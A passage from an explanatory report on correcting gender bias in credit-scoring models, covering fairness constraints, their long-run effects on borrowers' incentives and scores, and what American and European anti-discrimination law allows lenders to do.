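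These costs are low, but reweighing could harm women who are underrated. It counts some past loans more heavily in training so that default is unrelated to group membership, which favours a group with a higher recorded default rate. In the three-file example, it would count each loan that a woman defaulted on 1.39 times and each loan that a woman repaid 0.97 times. Even a model that used gender would then predict a default rate of 8.4% for women with middling files, who default at 6%, and the lender would refuse them.

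Hurlin and colleagues used data on retail borrowers to test directly for gender differences. They rejected fairness for models that used gender as an input. Most models without gender passed, but some highly non-linear ones failed. When a model failed, they looked for a variable responsible and gave every applicant the same value for it. Changing one variable this way was sometimes enough for the model to pass with little loss of accuracy.

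This repair assumes that the variable is harmful. In the example with nurses, the blind model approves 60% of women and 43% of men, and a test of demographic parity would identify occupation as the cause of the gap. If the lender then treated everyone as having another job, approval rates would return to 40% for both groups, but the lender would be refusing 60 women whose risk is 6%.

Requiring equal default rates across groups also makes lending decisions less accurate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses calibrated American credit scores for black and white borrowers. Under the most accurate rule, 91% of approved white borrowers and 79% of approved black borrowers repay. Among refused applicants, 20% of the white and 13% of the black applicants would have repaid. Making both rates equal across the groups lowers accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. A simple cut-off can't achieve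 this for white borrowers, so the lender must sometimes refuse a safer applicant and approve a riskier one.

### When women are the riskier group

All of these effects can reverse. Suppose women default at 5%, 10% and 20% in the three kinds of file and men at 3%, 6% and 14%. The blind model now predicts 7.2% for a middling file and approves 80% of each group. Correcting the scores would deny loans to the 120 women with middling files. Demographic parity and equal opportunity would protect them, because the lender would rather accept a small loss on these women than refuse 280 profitable men. Averaging gender out would protect them too. Caire and Fernandez Vidal similarly warn that separate cut-offs don't help women where their loans go bad more often than men's.

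Women can also default more often than men on average but less often than men with the same file. With the original default rates, if 60 women have strong files, 60 have middling files and 180 have weak ones, women as a group default at 10.2%, slightly more than men. The blind model still overstates every woman's risk.

| Situation | Blind model (women / men approved) | Corrected scores | Corrected scores with demographic parity |
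|---|---|---|---|
| Women safer with the same file | 40% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 40% / 40% |
| Women riskier with the same file | 80% / 80% | 40% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Women safer with the same file, but with weaker files | 20% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% |

When women have weaker files, demographic parity corrects the error by making the lender approve exactly the 60 women with middling files whom the blind model wrongly refused. Equal opportunity has nearly the same effect. But the correction depends on how many women have each kind of file. If 30 of the women with strong files had weak ones instead, the corrected scores would approve 30% of women, and demographic parity would push the lender to approve another 30 women at a risk of 14%.

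## Do the corrections last once borrowers and data respond?

A correction that works for one batch of applicants can fail for a later one because it changes who gets loans. Borrowers' scores then change as they repay or default, and the lender retrains its model on the new loans. People who expect a different standard may also prepare more or less before applying.

The training data alone can cause this. In the three-file example, suppose the lender uses corrected scores for one year and then has to return to a gender-blind model, which it trains on that year's loans. The only borrowers with middling files that year were women, who default at 6%. The new model therefore predicts 6% for every middling file, and the lender approves 280 men whose risk is 10%. A year later the data include those men, the prediction returns to 8.8%, and the lender refuses all middling files, including women's.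 The lender can avoid this by keeping gender in the model, provided it also keeps older data on the men it now refuses.

### When a quota ends a bad belief

In Arrow's theory, people's preparation depends on the standard they expect to face. Coate and Loury study whether a quota can break the self-fulfilling equilibrium that results. Their quota requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. The equivalent rule in lending is demographic parity.

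The corrections last under one of the two tests used earlier to illustrate Arrow's theory, but not under the other. Suppose in both cases that four in five applicants are men, and that the lender earns 2 on a prepared borrower and loses 3 on an unprepared one.

With the pass-or-fail test, the lender approves the 70% of men who pass and no women. Under a quota, it must approve 70% of women too. Only half of women pass, so it also approves two in five of those who fail. Preparing is now worth 0.3 to a woman instead of nothing, and the share of women who prepare rises from 20% to 44%. The lender makes money on women who pass if at least 40% of women prepare, so the regulator could lift the quota after one round.

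The other test can also give an unclear result. The lender approves men with unclear results but not women, so 79% of men and 16% of women get loans. To meet a quota of 79% for women, it has to approve every woman with an unclear result and half of those who clearly fail. A woman who doesn't prepare then has a 65% chance of a loan, so preparing is worth 0.35 to her, down from 0.4 before the quota. As fewer women prepare, the lender has to approve even more of those who fail.

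| | Pass-or-fail test | Test with unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved before the quota | 0% | 16% |
| Women approved under the quota | 70% | 79% |
| Women who prepare before the quota | 20% | 40% |
| Women who prepare after one round | 44% | 35% |
| Women who prepare in the long run | 60% | 30% |
| Women who prepare once the quota ends | 60% | 40% |

Coate and Loury call the outcome in the last column a patronising equilibrium. Women get as many loans as men, but the lender still correctly believes that fewer women are prepared. At the earlier default rates for prepared and unprepared borrowers, 13.3% of the women who borrow now default, up from 4%, compared with 5.7% of the men. If the quota ends, the lender goes back to refusing women with unclear results.

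What separates the two cases is how the approval rate responds to the standard once people have adjusted. Let *s* be the lowest signal the lender accepts, and π(s) the share of a group that prepares when it faces that standard. In the notation used for Arrow's theory, the approval rate is

A(s) = π(s) × [1 − F_q(s)] + [1 − π(s)] × [1 − F_u(s)]

If the approval rate A(s) always falls as the standard s rises, each approval rate corresponds to a single standard. A lender that must approve women and men at the same rate then has to hold them to the same standard, so they prepare equally and the bad belief disappears. Coate and Loury prove that no unequal equilibrium survives in this case. If A(s) rises over some range, two different standards can produce the same approval rate. For example, if a lender using the three-result test starts approving 29% of the women who clearly fail, its overall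 approval rate for women falls from 79% to 75% because so many women stop preparing. If it approves 57% of the women who clearly fail, the overall rate returns to 79%.

Their rule of thumb is that a quota will work if the test is a weak indicator of who has prepared, or if preparing isn't worthwhile for the average person even under the standard that rewards it most. A quota may also work when neither condition holds.

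The outcome also depends on how many applicants are women. The lender lowers its standard for women because there are few of them, so this costs less than turning away good male customers. If half the applicants were women, the lender with the three-result test would instead refuse some men with unclear results and approve all the women who had them. The share of women who prepare would jump to 70%, and after a few rounds both groups would settle there. With the pass-or-fail test and equal numbers, the lender would expect to lose 1.2 on each woman who passes and earn only 0.86 on each man, so it would comply by lending to nobody, and men's preparation would fall to 20% too. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that a quota can equalise beliefs by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

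Coate and Loury prefer to pay members of the disadvantaged group who succeed. With the three-result test, a bonus worth a tenth of the value of a loan would raise the share of women who prepare to 44%. The lender approves women with unclear results if at least about 43% of women prepare, so it would start approving them, and 70% of women would still prepare after the bonus ended. A small payment to the lender for each loan to a woman would also work in this example. A payment above 3 would backfire, because lending to unprepared women would become profitable and no woman would need to prepare. Where women get no loans at all, none can earn the bonus, and Coate and Loury see a quota as the only way to make progress.

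They also warn that if preparing really costs one group more, and both groups already face fairly lenient standards, even a modest preference for that group widens the gap in preparation.

After a correction to an underrated group's scores, the lender approves women with middling files because they repay, not because a quota requires it. But the correction still lowers the standard for approval, so a woman has less reason to turn a middling file into a strong one and more reason to turn a weak file into a middling one. Which effect is larger depends on how many women could make each improvement, which the theory does not determine.

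### Loans that raise or lower scores

Even if nobody changes how much they prepare, a loan can leave a borrower better or worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with the score rule described earlier, in which only a loan can change a borrower's score. They add up the expected changes across a group:

average change in score = Σ (share of the group with score x) × (share of them approved) × (expected change from a loan at score x)

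The *outcome curve* plots the average change in a group's credit score against the share of the group that gets loans. It rises while the lender is approving safe applicants, peaks where the next borrower would gain nothing on average, and then falls, possibly below zero. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful if the group's average score falls, and relatively harmful if the group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximised profit.

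The three-file example gives two such curves. Suppose again that repaying a loan adds 5 points and defaulting subtracts 60.

| Lender's rule | Women approved | Men approved | Average change, women | Average change, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scores, cut-off of 8% | 40% | 40% | +1.22 | +0.70 |
| Corrected scores, cut-off of 8% | 80% | 40% | +1.66 | +0.70 |
| Approve all strong and middling files | 80% | 80% | +1.66 | +0.10 |
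| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | +0.84 | −1.50 |

Correcting the scores raises women's approval rate to the level at which women gain most, and leaves men's at the level at which men gain most. If a lender then restores demographic parity by approving men with middling credit files, men lose most of their gain, because those additional borrowers default too often to benefit. If it instead restores parity by refusing the women the correction had let it approve, women lose a quarter of their gain.

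Liu and colleagues assume that the lender is stricter than the borrower's own interest requires, so that every profitable loan raises the borrower's expected score. They then prove that a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each help a disadvantaged group, leave it where it was or harm it. Harm is more likely when the group is small because, as with the quota, the lender would rather make bad loans to a few people than turn away many good customers. When the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, equal opportunity avoids active harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it.

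Equal opportunity can also lead the lender to approve too few people. If a group has a lower approval rate overall, but its members who would repay are already more likely to be approved than those in the other group, equal opportunity makes the lender approve fewer of the group than it would have otherwise. This happens when creditworthiness varies a great deal within the group.

Liu and colleagues also show that if a lender systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to that group both with and without demographic parity. Under a further condition, the same holds for equal opportunity. The group is then further from the point where more loans would hurt it, so a constraint that increases lending has more room to help. They conclude that measurement error should count in favour of such constraints. That is right for a group with a low approval rate, but requiring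 demographic parity doesn't help the women in the three-file example, because the blind model already meets it.

A lender could target the outcome itself by choosing the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a similar idea to training, where the algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose measured later effects stay within set limits. Both approaches require knowing how a loan will affect people, which is harder to establish than an approval rate.

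The simulation in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and compares black and white borrowers. A repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose default risk is below 33%. When the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowers the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation raise it by similar amounts. When the lender loses ten times as much, it lends more cautiously and none of the three rules lowers the average. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the point changes are assumed, and the simulation covers only one round of lending.

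### Can the fairer rule also be the more profitable one?

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses almost the same model to study the lender's side. It lets the lender put more or less weight on fairness, and looks for cases where a larger weight would have been better for both the lender and borrowers once scores had changed.

The lender in the earlier example earns $80 on a repaid loan and loses $920 on a default, so it breaks even on average when an applicant's risk of default is 8%. But if she repays and her risk drops to 7.5%, her next loan earns the lender $5 on average. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Approving her is therefore worth about $4.60. The theorem generalises this to cases where the fairness measure depends only on the refusal rate of the worse-off group, and a loan at the break-even point leaves the borrower cheaper to serve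 than a refusal would. In these cases, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice, because some larger weight does at least as well for both sides and better for one.

The result is weaker when the lender has to close the gap between groups. The lender may then reject more applicants from the better-off group, and the theorem holds only if it gains more on one group than it loses on the other. This condition was not met in a simulation with 500,000 applicants drawn from the American scores, 12% of them black. The lender raised the minimum score for white applicants from about 600 to 700, and its later losses were smallest when it ignored fairness. Under the worst-off measure, it did better with a minimum score of 580 for black applicants than with one of 655.

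The argument depends on repayment making people safer borrowers, not just making them look safer. The model assumes this, because in it a higher score always means a lower risk. But if a woman who was creditworthy all along gets a loan, her score might rise with no change in her true risk. The lender would still gain from lending to her, but the reason would be that it had underrated her.

The same simulations show that accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a policy's success. In one case, scores could only fall. As the lender gave fairness more weight, more black borrowers defaulted and their creditworthiness declined, but the lender's accuracy improved because it could now correctly refuse them.

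*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated the process over many rounds, again with black and white borrowers. It tested 768 combinations of lending rule, lender's profits and score changes, and measured how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting value. The choice between equal opportunity and profit maximisation explained 77% of the variation in that increase, and the gap grew less under profit maximisation.

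This is weaker evidence against equal opportunity than it seems. The measure tracks growth in the gap, so a lender that starts with a large gap and keeps it scores well. Equal opportunity also doesn't aim at equal approval rates. The simulation does show that a lender can satisfy one constraint in every round while moving further from meeting another. The lending rule mattered far more than how much a repayment or default changed people's scores.

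### Constraints that change the reasons to prepare

In Coate and Loury's model, and in its 2019 extension by Liu and colleagues, people have more incentive to prepare when preparing raises their chance of approval by more. In the patronising equilibrium under the quota, the lender approves everyone who is prepared, but it also approves 70% of unprepared women and only 30% of unprepared men. Demographic parity holds, and so does equal opportunity if the prepared are counted as the people who deserve a loan. Only equalized odds rules out this equilibrium, because it also requires equal approval rates for unprepared women and men. When approval rates are equal within both the prepared and unprepared groups, women and men have the same incentive to prepare.

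In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) reach a related result about crime. People in their model decide whether to commit a crime, and groups differ in their legal opportunities. The rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates for each group, because punishment deters only to the extent that it depends on guilt. Other common fairness constraints, including calibration, can conflict with minimizing crime. The result depends on evidence being equally reliable for every group, which is doubtful in lending, given that the European car-loan files predicted default much less well for women than for men.

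Separate scoring rules can also backfire when women's files differ from men's. In the earlier example of a gender-blind test that only 70% of prepared women pass, the lender approved everyone who passed, and 44% of women prepared. Suppose the lender now adds gender to the model and finds that women who pass default at 10.3%, which is more than the blind model predicted and above the lender's 10% cut-off. It refuses them all. Women then gain nothing by preparing, so the share who prepare drops to 20% and women become riskier borrowers on average.

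Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules lead every group to the best attainable rate of preparation if some rule can identify the prepared members of each group almost perfectly. Otherwise, separate rules can trap a group that starts with a low rate. Subsidising the cost of preparing raises the disadvantaged group's rate in both cases. The proofs assume that the institution has unlimited data and that people know how it treats their group. Separate scoring approves more of the women whom a blind model underrates, so for them it works in the opposite direction from the example.

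In *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2019) assume that an institution's selection policy directly changes the share of qualified people in each group, without modeling individual choice. They give conditions under which the groups become equal without a fairness constraint, and show that imposing demographic parity can then disrupt the process. Where the groups would otherwise stay unequal, demographic parity may make them equal, but sometimes with fewer qualified people than before.

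### Temporary or permanent?

Hu and Chen (2018) make the most optimistic case for a temporary measure in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. Employers in their model must hire equally from both groups for entry-level jobs but can choose the best performers for permanent ones. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, this provably leads to an equitable long-term equilibrium in the permanent market. Workers build individual records in the entry-level jobs, and those records improve their group's reputation, so the constraint can eventually be lifted. Workers still have to perform well to get a permanent job, so easier entry doesn't remove their reason to invest the way Coate and Loury's quota did. A lending version might require equal approval rates for small starter loans and leave larger loans unconstrained.

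Fang and Moro are less hopeful. They find across the literature that inequality typically remains possible under a quota, and that policies that do rule it out tend to depend on special modeling assumptions.

Whether a measure can be temporary depends on what caused the gap. If the cause is a self-fulfilling belief, a temporary measure is enough, provided it raises the share of creditworthy people in the group to the point where the lender would approve its members anyway. A measure can also be temporary if the cause is a lack of information. Komiyama and Noda's subsidy for hiring from an unfamiliar group, for example, can stop once firms have learned enough about that group. But if the gap exists because a gender-blind model averages women and men with the same credit file, adding gender to the model corrects it only while gender stays in. The error returns when the lender removes gender,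 unless women and men with the same file have begun to repay at the same rate or the file now includes whatever makes women safer borrowers.

These results are all theorems or simulations, and none of these works follows real borrowers at a lender that adopted a fairness constraint. The credit score simulations use real borrower data but rely on assumptions about how borrowers would respond, and they compare racial groups. The closest field evidence in lending comes from AB Bank Zambia's scorecard, but the bank's record does not show whether women prepared differently.

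Employment offers a better test of temporary measures. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American workplaces that became subject to federal affirmative-action rules when their firms became government contractors. The black share of employees rose by about 0.8 percentage points over five years, and kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. He attributes this partly to employers finding better ways to screen applicants. A lender that improved its screening by using gender would lose that improvement once it had to stop using gender.

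## Which corrections does the law allow?

Lenders in the United States and the European Union may not add gender to a credit model, although that is the most direct way to correct women's scores. Both jurisdictions treat it as discrimination against men with the same credit files. The law is less clear about methods that use gender only to build or check a model.

### Treatment and impact in American law

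American lenders once commonly discounted a married woman's income because they expected her to stop working when she had children. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which at first covered only sex and marital status. It forbids lenders to discriminate on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under its commentary on scoring, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound score may use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, but no other protected characteristic.

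Lawyers call it *disparate treatment* when a lender treats people differently because of such a characteristic. Accurate statistics are no defence, so the act covers statistical discrimination as well as discrimination motivated by dislike. In the three-file example, a gender-aware model approves women with middling files, who default at 6%, and refuses men with the same files, who default at 10%. Both predictions are correct, but the act protects men as well as women, and each of those men would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

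*Disparate impact* means that a neutral policy does disproportionate harm to one group without a good enough reason. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised it as the "effects test". A practice could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm, unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. A gender-blind model that refuses women who are safe borrowers might seem clearly open to challenge under this test.

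In practice, the effects test would have helped these women little. The blind model in the three-file example approves 40% of women and 40% of men, so there is no approval gap to challenge. In the variant where women have weaker files, it approves 20% of women and 40% of men, which is better evidence of a disparate effect. But the lender would answer that its score predicts default, and the women would need to point to an equally good method with a smaller gap. A gender-aware model would be disparate treatment, so they would have to find new, neutral information that captured why women repay better.

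### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule unchanged in April 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July, but the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

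The dispute is mainly about the wording of the credit act. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of sex or race, and the Supreme Court read those words as covering the effects of a policy. The CFPB argues that the credit act has no such language and that the old rule relied entirely on congressional committee reports. Opponents reply that the credit act's phrase "on the basis of" can cover effects too, and that a Senate committee told courts and agencies in a 1976 report that they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers effects.

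Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing and advocacy groups filed the first in Washington in May 2026 (National Law Review, *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback*, 2026). The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, explains their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

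Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognise it. However, some federal agencies have given up disparate impact claims, and the Federal Trade Commission joined them in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### European law

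A 2004 European directive requires equal treatment of women and men in the supply of goods and services, including loans. It forbids direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

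The directive originally let member states exempt insurers, who could then charge women and men different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The court held that an exemption with no end date conflicted with the directive's own goal of equal treatment, so it did not need to find the statistics wrong. Lenders never had this exemption, but the judgment makes it hard for them to defend a gender-aware score by showing that it is accurate.

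In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied the same principle to credit. It prohibited the lender Svea Ekonomi from scoring applicants by characteristics that included sex and first language. The company had refused credit to a man who would have received it if he had been a woman.

Two newer laws add duties for automated scoring. The AI Act of 2024 classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must look for biases in the training data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. As passed, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex. It also entitles people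 to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

Lenders have more freedom in some other countries. AB Bank Zambia has used gender in its scorecard since 2019. In its 2018 principles, Singapore's central bank asks financial firms to justify using personal attributes in automated decisions but does not forbid it.

### A comparison of legal regimes

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley and colleagues used their simulation of an online lender to compare three kinds of law. The first lets lenders collect gender data and use it in the model, the second lets them collect it but not use it, and the third forbids them to collect it. The researchers built models that complied with each kind of law, then compared how the models treated women and how much profit they made.

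Forbidding lenders to use gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable. Three partial remedies keep gender out of the model's inputs. If a lender knows its past borrowers' gender, it can rebalance the training data or choose the model's settings by checking how they affect women. Otherwise, it can estimate gender from other information. In tests, all three remedies reduced discrimination, with varying effects on profit.

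Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, concludes that lenders should collect protected characteristics responsibly and that the law needs updating. Two of the study's four researchers worked for a Philippine bank, and banks would benefit from looser rules, but the data are public, so other researchers can check the results. A bigger limitation is that the data come from one lender. Where women default more often than men with the same file, the same change in the law would lower women's scores.

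### For and against the ban

That possibility is the main reason to keep the ban. Lenders allowed to use gender would use it both for and against women, and women in markets with a long history of exclusion might lose. American law already avoids this problem for elderly applicants by letting a score count age in their favour but not against them. Congress could write a similar exception for women, but it would openly favour one sex, and the CFPB already argues that pressure on lenders to balance outcomes between groups raises constitutional concerns.

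People also want lenders to judge them as individuals, and the gender-aware model rejects creditworthy men with middling files partly because of a trait they did not choose. But the ban does not mean that anyone is assessed individually, since a blind model also scores a woman as part of a group. If all 1,000 applicants borrowed and the lender priced each loan by its predicted risk, women would in effect pay for seven or eight of the men's defaults.

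Privacy is a reason not to record gender, because a loan officer may see it or a marketing department may use it. People who are neither women nor men may also have to choose a category that doesn't fit. These are real drawbacks, but a first name often reveals gender anyway, and a lender could keep the information in a separate file that only auditors can open.

The ban on using gender is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can read the list of variables in a model, whereas testing whether a score is calibrated for women takes thousands of loans with known outcomes. Forbidding lenders to record gender for audits has no comparable advantage, and it stops them from finding out whether their scores underrate women. The case for letting lenders measure this error is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them use gender in decisions.

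### The corrections one by one

Some entries in the table are inferences from the wording of the rules, because neither American nor European law addresses every method by name.

| Correction | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gender as an input, separate models or separate cut-offs | Illegal | Illegal |
| Loan programme for women only | Illegal for commercial lenders, possible for some non-profit and public programmes | Possible only under narrow exceptions |
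| New information that predicts repayment for everyone | Legal | Legal |
| Neutral variable chosen in order to favour women | Illegal | Unsettled |
| Gender used in training but not in decisions | Unsettled, and probably illegal for most loans other than mortgages | Unsettled |
| Random trial loans to refused applicants | Legal | Legal |
| Gender used only for auditing | Legal for some tests, unsettled for others | Legal, with data-protection safeguards |

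Until 2026, commercial lenders in the United States could treat underrated women differently only through a special purpose credit programme, which could serve a group whose members would probably be refused, or offered worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. The 120 women with middling files fit that description. The new rule forbids commercial lenders to use sex, race, colour or national origin to decide who is eligible. The text of the rule, in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, limits this prohibition to commercial lenders, although the summary does not. Non-profit organisations can still run programmes for their members or for an economically disadvantaged group, and governments can authorise programmes by law. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew guidance in favour of special purpose credit programmes, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era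 credit guidance*.

Under American law, whether a lender may use a neutral variable now depends on the lender's intention. The CFPB's new commentary forbids proxies that a lender designs or applies to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A lender may use occupation because it predicts default, even if this helps nurses, most of whom are women, but the same model is illegal if the lender adds occupation to raise women's scores. The rule would probably also forbid training a model to equalise approval rates through proxies. Using better information about income or savings is safer, provided the lender chooses it because it predicts repayment.

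Methods that use gender only in training are harder to classify. Averaging gender out gives women and men with the same file the same score, and its purpose is to remove the influence of gender, so a lender could argue that it treats nobody differently. Reweighing past loans to help women is more open to the objection about intention. Outside mortgages, American lenders also generally may not ask for an applicant's sex, and if they collect it for a self-test, they may not consider it when they evaluate creditworthiness. Using it to train a score would probably break that rule.

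A self-test is a study that a lender runs to check its own compliance with the act. Regulation B allows lenders to collect gender for this purpose, but the 2026 rule makes the scope of this permission less clear. If the act no longer covers the effects of a neutral score, a study of whether the score underrates women may not count as a test of compliance. Lenders also asked whether they could still estimate applicants' characteristics for audits, as Coots and colleagues did with first names. The CFPB declined to answer in the rule, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

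Outside auditors have also lost a possible source of data, because the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from the information that small-business lenders must report. A regulator that wants to compare women and men who pay the same interest rate will have to ask lenders for those rates.

European lenders have more freedom to audit. Data-protection law requires a lawful reason for processing anyone's gender, but does not include it in the specially protected categories, such as health or ethnicity. The AI Act's duty to look for bias may even make such audits necessary. If an audit finds that women are underrated, the lender still cannot add gender to the score. It can look for better information about every applicant, or relax its cut-off for everyone. As the three-file example showed, relaxing the cut-off would give underrated women loans, but it would also approve riskier men and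 reduce the lender's profit.
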